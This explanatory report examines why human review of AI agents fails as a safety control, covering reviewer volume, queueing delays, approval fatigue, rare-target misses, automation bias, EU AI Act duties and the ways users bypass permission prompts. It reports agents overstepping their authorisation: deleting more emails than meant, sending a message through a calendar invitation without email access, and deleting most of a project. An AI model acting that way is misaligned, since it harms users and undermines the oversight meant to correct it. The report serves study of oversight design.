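# The weaknesses of human review as a safety control for AI systems: volume, expertise and privacy

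## What is human review of an AI system meant to achieve?

In human review of an AI system, a person checks what the system proposes or produces, either before or after it takes effect. For example, a radiologist might compare her own reading of a scan with a program's suggestion, or a programmer might read code written by a model before adding it to a product. Policy documents often call this "human oversight" or keeping a "human in the loop". As a safety control, review is meant to stop harmful actions and wrong outputs without stopping too much good work. It has three well-known weaknesses: people cannot keep up with the number of decisions, reviewers without the right knowledge miss errors or introduce new ones, and reviewing exposes private content to the reviewer.

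These weaknesses matter more now that AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting itself, such as by running commands, sending messages or editing files. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition, but considers the common feature to be that agents decide what actions to take and then take them. Ordinary software mostly follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that an agent can instead accept a high-level goal and choose the intermediate steps as it goes. Nobody therefore has a complete list in advance of what it might do.

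### Where a person can check an agent's work

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy a code repository, where a team keeps its shared code and the history of changes to it. The agent is to delete unused files, make function names consistent and remove stale branches (parallel versions of the code for trying things out). One branch that looks stale holds a colleague's unfinished work.

The programmer can start by checking the plan. It might include the line "remove branches with no activity for 90 days", and she can object before any are removed. This takes little time, since one reading covers the whole task. But the plan doesn't list the branches that the rule covers, so she may not know that one of them is her colleague's.

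She can also check each action through per-action approval, which requires the agent to get a person's consent before each action of a given kind. The agent sends a permission prompt, a message that asks her to allow or refuse one action. Here the prompt shows a delete command with the branch's name in it, and refusing it prevents the loss. But this may well be the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, after a long run of harmless renames.

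Once the agent has finished, she can compare the main code before and after. This is a good way to spot a function that no longer works, but it will not show the missing branch, because the branch was never part of the main code. Finally, somebody can read the log of every command the agent ran. The deletion is easy to see there, but by then the work can be recovered only if a copy survives somewhere.

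Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate these checks by what they can accomplish. They use "control" for operational measures, such as refusing the delete command, that are meant to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. "Oversight" mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and is meant to detect and repair failures and improve incentives. Reading the log the next day is an example. The programmer's check on the finished code is control if the changes take effect only once she agrees, because she can still prevent a failure. If the changes are already live, her check is oversight, because she can only find a failure.

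What a review catches also depends on who does it. The user who set the task knows what she meant by "tidy". Her colleague would recognise the branch as his own. A domain expert, such as a security engineer, might notice that one of the "unused" files protected against intruders, which the other two would miss. The agent's developer may have staff or contractors who read sessions from many customers and can spot a fault that recurs across hundreds of repositories, but they don't know what this particular team wanted and are unfamiliar with its code.

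### How to tell whether review works

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions or wrong outputs that she stops. Her false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or correct outputs that she blocks or changes. The base rate is the share of all reviewed items that are harmful or wrong.

The table below uses invented figures to compare two reviewers making the same 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are harmful (a base rate of 2%). The attentive reviewer reads every request, while the inattentive one refuses every twentieth request without reading it. The inattentive reviewer's results are expected averages.

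| | Harmful (20) | Harmless (980) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer refuses | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Attentive reviewer approves | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Inattentive reviewer refuses | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Inattentive reviewer approves | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Both reviewers approve 95% of requests, so a manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell them apart. The attentive reviewer has a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of about 3.6%, while for the inattentive reviewer both rates are 5%.

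If *b* is the base rate of harmful requests, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then a reviewer refuses a share of requests equal to *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*. All three rates are unknown, so the same approval rate is consistent with many different catch rates. When harmful requests are rare, the catch rate has little effect on the approval rate. At a base rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches every harmful request has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none, with the same false alarm rate. Nearly all other variation in the approval rate comes from false alarms. A very high approval rate may therefore mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, or that the agent seldom asks for anything harmful and the reviewer rarely refuses harmless requests.

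If harmful requests were much rarer, the reviewer would also have good reason to wonder whether her effort was worth it. In the table, 15 of the attentive reviewer's 50 refusals are right. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and she still refused the same shares of harmful and harmless requests, about one refusal in 50 would be right.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful requests they stop, requires knowing which requests were harmful. An organisation can plant harmful requests and count how many the reviewer stops, or have a better-informed person recheck a sample of what the reviewer approved. Even then, every miss counts equally in the rate, although losing a code branch is much worse than having a badly named function.

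### What a reviewer needs

To achieve a high catch rate with few false alarms, a reviewer needs enough time for each item, enough knowledge to judge it, access to the relevant content, and the authority to refuse. Authority is the one requirement an organisation can meet simply by deciding to, although many grant it only on paper. Manheim and Homewood describe a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which gives "a veneer of human oversight" to an essentially automated process.

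The known weaknesses lie in the other three. Reviewers have less time for each request as the number of requests grows, and approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that comes with answering many similar requests, can set in before they run out of time. They lack the necessary knowledge when the agent works in a field they have not mastered. Seeing the content reduces the privacy of the people it is about. For example, the programmer has to open a file of customer records to judge whether it is safe to delete.

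### The case for human review

One reason to rely on human review is that a person often knows something the system does not. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The agent deletes everything in either group, when the user wanted to delete only the messages that belonged to both. In another example, an agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Neither case involves a malfunction or an attacker. The agent stays within its permissions and pursues the goal it was given, but in a way the user never meant to authorise. These are illustrations, not reports of incidents, but they show why such mistakes would be hard to catch with a filter for forbidden actions, since deleting emails is usually fine. The user would recognise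 the mistake at once, so this argument supports review by the user much more than review by a contractor who has never met her.

Human review is also meant to handle unfamiliar cases. According to Manheim and Homewood, a system can do without human judgement only if its designers can specify its limits in advance for every situation in which those limits must hold. Engineers can do this for a fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise anyway, but not for an agent whose surroundings change and whose range of actions is open-ended. Somebody then has to judge the cases that the rules did not foresee. That person may still judge them badly, and Manheim and Homewood insist that a reviewer must understand the system well enough to detect its failures.

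The remaining argument for human review is accountability. Li and colleagues, in a paper adapted from the AI company Perplexity's response to a US government consultation, observe that conventional computer security relies partly on auditing and real-world consequences to deter many malicious people. An AI agent has no job or reputation to lose, but a named person who approves its actions does, and anyone harmed can ask that person for an explanation. This accountability is useful even when reviewers catch only a modest share of problems. But an organisation can misuse it by blaming the approver for decisions she had no real chance to examine.

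### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that tidies code would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

Under Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets it out, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to

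- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which makes review a backstop. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

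Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Of the four needs above, the two articles cover authority well and are fairly explicit about knowledge. They do not limit how many decisions one person may oversee or specify a catch rate that would count as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes the lack of clear standards for "effective" oversight, and for when overseers recognise automation bias, as an unsolved problem. The duty on automation bias falls on providers. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal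 analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address the system's design and context of use as causes of the bias. A provider can warn an overseer about over-reliance but have no control over how much time her employer gives her for each case.

As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2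 August 2030 to comply.

### What respondents told CAISI

The EU has legislated, while the United States has so far only asked for information. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's roundup of the replies, counts over 80 substantive ones. It reports that respondents repeatedly said human oversight should scale with an agent's autonomy and with the stakes, so that a person decides on consequential actions. ServiceNow, Intuit, Okta and Docusign all took this position, and Docusign gave the example of a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint.

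Several respondents wanted more than a general commitment to keeping people involved. CCC and CRA (2026), two bodies that represent computing researchers, urged NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific, testable practices for coding agents. They asked for accountable roles such as code owner and security reviewer, approval gates for the agent's contributions, and criteria for when human oversight is adequate. The request for criteria comes closest to filling the gap in the EU's text. FAI's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* argues that limits on an agent's access always leave some risk that can only be addressed while the agent is running. It proposes that CAISI treat oversight as a separate technical layer and standardise reports of near misses, including blocked attempts. Unlike an approval rate, such reports would help to show what the checks stop.

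Others doubted that people could stay as involved as they had been. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) says that agents used to finish their tasks quickly while people remained meaningfully in the loop, but that long autonomous runs are increasingly common. Anthropic argued against requiring approval for every action, telling CAISI that much of the efficiency benefit would disappear and the person might as well do the task. It would instead have people set direction, review outputs and intervene when something goes wrong.

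Anthropic sells agents and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but the point about efficiency still holds, because answering forty prompts could easily take the programmer longer than deleting the files herself. How much safety she would lose by dropping the prompts depends on how many harmful requests she was catching when she answered every prompt.

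## Why can people not keep up with approving every action?

Approving every action takes reviewer time equal to the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. An organisation can greatly increase the number of requests by running more or faster agents, but it cannot make people read much faster. This limit applies even to an expert reviewer who stays fully alert, so it is separate from the loss of attention that long runs of prompts can cause.

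### How many reviewers do ten agents need?

In a hypothetical case, an agent sends 60 permission prompts an hour, and a careful reviewer needs 30 seconds to read each one. Reading them all takes 30 minutes, or half of the reviewer's time. Ten such agents would occupy five reviewers working without breaks.

A reviewer can check a command that renames a file within thirty seconds, but many other commands take longer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents damage and leak users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command is two words long, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, so the reviewer must read the script to know what they are approving. If one request in ten takes five minutes to review, the average review time rises from 30 to 57 seconds, and the ten agents need nearly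 ten reviewers.

Checks that let a person do more than approve or reject an action probably take even longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one such check, "return of control" on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, which lets the operator change an action's details or supply missing context before the action runs.

The reviewer is usually the user, who has her own work to do and so has less time than the full-time reviewer in the example. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that she must pursue her goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether its steps are safe and foreseeing their consequences. If she can spare ten minutes an hour for this, she can properly read 20 of the agent's 60 prompts.

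### Why does delay grow before capacity runs out?

A reviewer who is busy only half the time can still have a queue, because requests arrive unevenly. Three may come within ten seconds and then none for four minutes, and she cannot use the quiet minutes to work ahead.

The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average delay:

average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

"Time in the system" runs from when a request arrives until the reviewer answers it. If she spends 30 seconds on each request, she can answer 120 an hour, which is the service rate.

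| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Average number of unanswered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes | 19 |

The average delay doubles between the last two rows, which differ by six requests an hour. At 119 requests an hour, it reaches an hour, even though the reviewer still has a little capacity left.

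The University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012) derives the formula from the average length of the queue. If *ρ* is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, the average number of requests in the system is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), which is 9 when *ρ* is 0.9. A new request therefore has nine others ahead of it on average. At half a minute each, the reviewer takes an average of five minutes to finish all ten.

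At 120 requests an hour, exactly the rate the reviewer can handle, the backlog tends to grow without limit, because she loses some time to random lulls and has no spare capacity to make it up. The five reviewers in the example would be in this position, since ten agents would keep them at exactly full load. Above that rate, the backlog grows in proportion to time. At 130 requests an hour, she ends an eight-hour day with about 80 unanswered.

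The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long.
- One reviewer answers requests in order of arrival and works whenever any are waiting.
- The queue can grow to any length, and the system has run long enough to settle down.

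Real review times may well be more uneven than this. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human review of AI output with a more general formula, in which the wait before a review starts equals *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × the average review time. Here *c*² measures how uneven the review times are, and equals their variance divided by the square of their average. For the exponential distribution, *c*² is 1, which gives the simpler formula.

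Suppose 108 requests arrive each hour and every review takes exactly 30 seconds. Then *c*² is 0 and the average time to an answer is just under three minutes. Now suppose that nine reviews in ten take 10 seconds and the tenth takes three and a half minutes. The average review still takes 30 seconds, so a manager who tracked only that average would see no difference, but *c*² is 4 and the average time to an answer is almost 12 minutes.

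The assumption about arrivals also fails when agents wait for each answer, because they send no new requests while waiting. Ten such agents can never have more than ten requests outstanding, so overloading the reviewer leaves agents idle. If the reviewer answers 120 requests an hour, each agent gets 12 answers. At one request per minute of work, each agent works for 12 minutes and waits for the other 48, so the ten agents together do as much work as two that never wait.

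A long queue also gives the reviewer a reason to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo note that time spent on one item delays everything else in the queue, so a careful check causes more delay when the queue is long. In their model, the reviewer's best response is to let more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unread and to spend less time on the risky ones. The result is theoretical and assumes a reviewer who minimises total cost, but it means scrutiny can fall as the workload grows even if nobody gets tired or careless.

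### Why does the load grow while reading speed stays fixed?

The time reviewers must spend on approvals each hour is the number of agents multiplied by the actions each takes per hour, the share of those actions that need approval, and the time a person needs for each request. An agent that works twice as fast sends twice as many requests, and a user who runs three agents in parallel gets requests from all three.

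Longer tasks involve more approval requests, and Zhong and colleagues note that a single session can run to hundreds of steps. Longer tasks also make it more likely that the user is away when a request arrives. An agent that asks a question at one in the morning may get no answer until eight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about its coding agent, describes how Nuro, a developer of self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has finished code ready for review by morning. Nuro uses an automated check instead of approval prompts. If a person had to approve each action, Nuro would need staff working overnight.

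How often a tool needs approval for its actions depends on how its developer designed it. Zhong and colleagues gave four coding agents 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, and counted how often each needed the user to step in. The average per task was 0.4 for Codex, 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Their test program chose "don't ask again" wherever the tool offered it, so a user who decides each case would see more prompts. Codex needed the user least often because it first tries commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and prompts the user only when a command has to run outside it.

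Better design can cut the review load several times over, but this is a one-time saving, while the number of agents can keep rising. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, explains that if review capacity is fixed and demand grows at a compound rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of items that people review falls towards zero at the same rate. For example, if demand doubles every year, reviewers who can read everything today will be able to read half of all items next year and about 3% after five years.

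Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Fifty-eight percent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Half of all respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

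These are opinions, not measurements of reading speed. The sample also does not represent developers in general, because Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and their quality checks removed 380 of 583 submissions.

### What do extra reviewers cost?

An organisation with too few reviewers can add more, and in the simple queueing model this works very well if they all share one queue. With 600 requests an hour, six reviewers who each take 30 seconds per request would give an answer after about 48 seconds on average. But a shared queue only works if every reviewer can judge every request. If each reviewer handled only her own agents, at 100 requests an hour, answers would take three minutes on average, because one reviewer could have a long queue while a colleague had nothing to do.

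Reviewers who share a queue have to judge requests from tasks that somebody else set. A hired reviewer who saw the command to delete the colleague's unfinished branch would have to find out what the programmer had asked for and who still needed the branch. If this takes another 30 seconds per request, ten agents would keep ten reviewers busy instead of five. She could ask the programmer, but that would take up the programmer's time, which the organisation wanted to save.

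The reviewers must also coordinate. They have to agree on what to refuse and brief the next shift. Two of them may approve actions that are harmless separately but conflict, such as moving a folder and deleting its old location before the move has finished.

Experienced reviewers are also scarce. Bartolucci and Vivo measure capacity as the available time of people who can settle a case, often senior staff or a few specialists, so hiring juniors may add little. They also conclude that AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks, and if reviewing its output and later repairing missed errors takes less human time than doing the tasks by hand. Anthropic described a case that fails this test when it complained to CAISI that a person who approves every action might as well do the task.

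*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When requests exceed that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Each of these adds expense or delay, and organisations usually deploy agents to reduce both. An individual user can more easily turn off the approval prompts.

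### How do users escape the prompts?

Users can write a standing allow-rule, which lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking, or switch off the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code on the command line had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

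Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have rules that allow programs such as Python. Anthropic regards a rule that allows any Python command as essentially equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. The post does not make clear whether the percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Even if they are only of those who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users had removed most of the protection that shell prompts offer.

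These figures come from the company's own records, in a post that argues for replacing prompts with an automated check. They also don't show why people turned the prompts off. Some may have been working in a disposable environment with nothing valuable in it, where bypassing the prompts is reasonable. Gusto, one of the company's customers, said it adopted the automated check because of fatigue, as repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

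Writing rules in advance can be less safe than approving each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote four rules for an agent before a simulated day of 18 actions with others who approved actions one by one. The rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had authorised, than per-action approval did. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10 to 40 points, because only 16 of the 94 people in this first randomised sample wrote rules. The result was similar after the researchers added more rule-writers. People writing rules have to decide on cases they have not yet seen, without the description of a specific action that an approval prompt provides.

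Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 of the reports, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

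Of the 290 reports, researchers coded 80 as auto-approved, meaning that the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, an approval prompt had contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. Some reports fall into both groups, so the total is 105. In one case that the researchers attributed to rigid permission settings, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

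The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that prompts make no difference, because the reports cover 13 tools over two years, many may not mention the user's settings, and people rarely write a public report when nothing goes wrong. The study shows that agents running without approval prompts contribute to file losses and leaks, but not how often, or how many of the 80 reported incidents a prompt would have prevented.

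### What happened when one company doubled its output?

The most detailed evidence on reviewers with heavy workloads is about finished code, not individual actions. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

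Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not have caused all of the rise, since developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools. The researchers' main estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is a gain of 1.46 times for the same developer.

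Whatever the cause, the number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
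| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but not nearly enough to keep up. By a rough calculation from these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

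At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to completion. That figure fell in early 2026 as more changes bypassed human review, but reviewers had not caught up. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still near 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing its human reviewers.

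### What do flat merge and revert rates show?

Despite this, He and colleagues found that merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the shared code, fell from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence about quality, for the same reason that an approval rate is. Reverts are stronger evidence, because they happen after somebody has found a reason to remove a merged change. If the thinner review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, reverts should have become more common relative to other pull requests. The researchers also found that bug fixes by the same author within seven days were 5.3 percentage points more frequent after AI-written changes than after other changes. But new features were more frequent by nearly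 the same margin, which suggests busier authors more than faulty code. The researchers read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A slower or less visible decline could still have happened. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The revert rate therefore doesn't capture security holes that nobody has exploited yet, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, fewer may notice such faults. Even if the share of faulty changes stays steady, their number grows as developers make more changes. At the usage level of April 2026, developers' pull requests were up 1.8 times and their reverts 1.4 times.

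The flat rates also have more than one possible explanation. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have stopped many serious faults, so little changed when they read less. To tell which is right, the company would need to know what share of faults review caught before and after people began reading less, and neither rate measures that.

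### Is the same thing happening elsewhere?

This company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending on the tools, so its reviewers probably came under pressure sooner than those at most companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, with or without traces of AI. The study interprets this as a sign of reduced attention. Longer changes could also explain some of the fall, since a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on a change twice as long halves her rate.

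Estimates of how often code goes unreviewed depend heavily on how researchers count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated the rate of unreviewed pull requests for each project and then took the median, which keeps a few very busy projects from dominating the result. In the median project, almost no pull requests were merged without review. Across the whole sample, the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review was falling.

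Both findings can be true if most projects still review nearly everything and a minority with large volumes do not. The projects that skip reviews seem to do so selectively. They merged 69% of agent-written changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Their maintainers seem to have accepted that they cannot read everything and to be spending their time on the changes they consider riskier.

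## Do people notice the dangerous request among many routine ones?

In a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, paid testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands that appeared among routine permission prompts. A reviewer can miss a dangerous request for several reasons, though people usually attribute results like this to approval fatigue. For example, a programmer who asked an agent to tidy her code might approve 39 harmless renames and then the deletion of her colleague's branch.

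- She may no longer read the prompts. This is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps repeating without consequence.
- She may read the prompt but expect it to be harmless, because nearly all the others were. People miss more targets when targets are rare.
- She may see that the command deletes a branch and assume that the agent has checked whether anyone needs it. This is automation bias.

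Habituation, rare-target misses and automation bias can all lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous request, but they depend on different factors. Habituation should weaken when the prompt's appearance changes. Rare-target misses depend on how often the reviewer sees a harmful request. Automation bias can affect even the first prompt of the day, so shorter sessions would not prevent it.

### Do people stop reading a prompt they have seen before?

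Much of the evidence on habituation comes from security dialogs, the windows in which a computer asks whether to go ahead with something risky. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) made participants answer the same dialog repeatedly. The researchers then changed the text of a field that had been irrelevant, so that participants now needed it to choose correctly. Some versions of the dialog made users wait, or do something, before they could click the risky option. Participants who saw these were two to three times more likely to make an informed choice than those who saw an ordinary dialog.

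Everyone in that experiment had gone through many repetitions, so it could not show how much harm the repetition did. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues ran it again in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) and added groups that saw few repetitions. With the ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the changed text to about a third. With two designs that forced people to interact with the text itself, more repetition did not lower the share who responded. The 2013 study had tried requirements of this kind, such as retyping the text or sweeping the mouse across it.

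Habituation can start very early. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. But a familiar image takes less work to recognise, so lower brain activity need not mean that people would miss a change.

Outside the laboratory, users heed many warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined over 25 million warnings that the Firefox and Chrome browsers showed to real users. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords), a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that secures the connection to a website.

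Chrome's SSL warning did much worse, with 70.2% of users clicking through, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). The researchers suggested that either users were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones and possibly causing fatigue. The click-through rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show which sites were dangerous. Design also mattered, as the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62% after Google redesigned the warning.

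A dangerous permission prompt is probably harder to notice than a browser warning, because most people see phishing warnings only occasionally, while an agent can send dozens of prompts an hour in the same layout. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval prompts for agents, cites earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit because they resembled familiar boilerplate. Habituation can also carry over from ordinary notifications to a security warning that looks like them, so a programmer may have the habit before she sees her first prompt.

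### Why are rare dangers easier to miss?

People who look at every item can still miss what they are looking for if it rarely appears. The classic demonstration is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which observers searched for a tool among overlapping objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

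Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned whether the observers had failed to see the rare targets. They ran a similar search in which people could correct their previous answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggested that people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it too fast. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in a harder search, closer to real baggage screening, many of the extra misses remained even when people could correct themselves. Both kinds of error matter when a programmer reviews an agent's requests, because even if she notices a mistaken approval a second later, the command may already have run.

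Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, explains why the rarity of harmful requests would matter even if a reviewer read every request with equal care. Suppose a number can express how dangerous each request seems to her. The numbers for harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for harmful requests follow a curve of the same shape with an average of 2. The curves overlap, so some harmless requests seem more dangerous than some harmful ones, and she has to choose a threshold above which she refuses.

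If she wants to make as few errors as possible in total, she should refuse a request when it is more likely to be harmful than harmless. With *b* as the base rate, this puts the threshold at

1 + ½ × ln((1 − *b*) / *b*)

The threshold rises as harmful requests become rarer, and her catch rate falls with it.

| Base rate | Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
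| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. When only 0.1% of requests are dangerous, she makes the fewest errors by approving almost everything, because nearly every refusal would be a mistake.

A reviewer shouldn't count all errors equally when a miss can destroy a project and a false alarm wastes a minute. If one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the threshold at a base rate of 2% returns to 1.0, which raises the catch rate back to 84% and the false alarm rate back to 16%. In 1,000 requests, she would then stop about 17 of the 20 harmful ones and refuse about 155 harmless ones. Few users would put up with that for long, and the calculation also depends on her knowing the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

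Organisations can raise the base rate that reviewers experience. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding synthetic failures, known-bad outputs and replays of near misses to the stream of approvals, mainly to measure the catch rate. The paper notes that this can also help keep reviewers engaged. Adding 20 planted requests to 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful, raises the apparent base rate from 0.1% to about 2%. In the model, this would raise the catch rate from under 1% to about 17%, provided that the reviewer minds missing a planted request as much as a real one.

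### Do people assume that the agent knows best?

Early experiments on automation bias used aids for pilots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time, though the correct information was on the screen in both cases.

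Relying on an aid that is usually right can still be sensible, since checking takes time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a proposed change as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, and argues that checking must take less effort than accepting the change uncritically. On this view, telling people to be vigilant will do little if opening the relevant file still takes five minutes.

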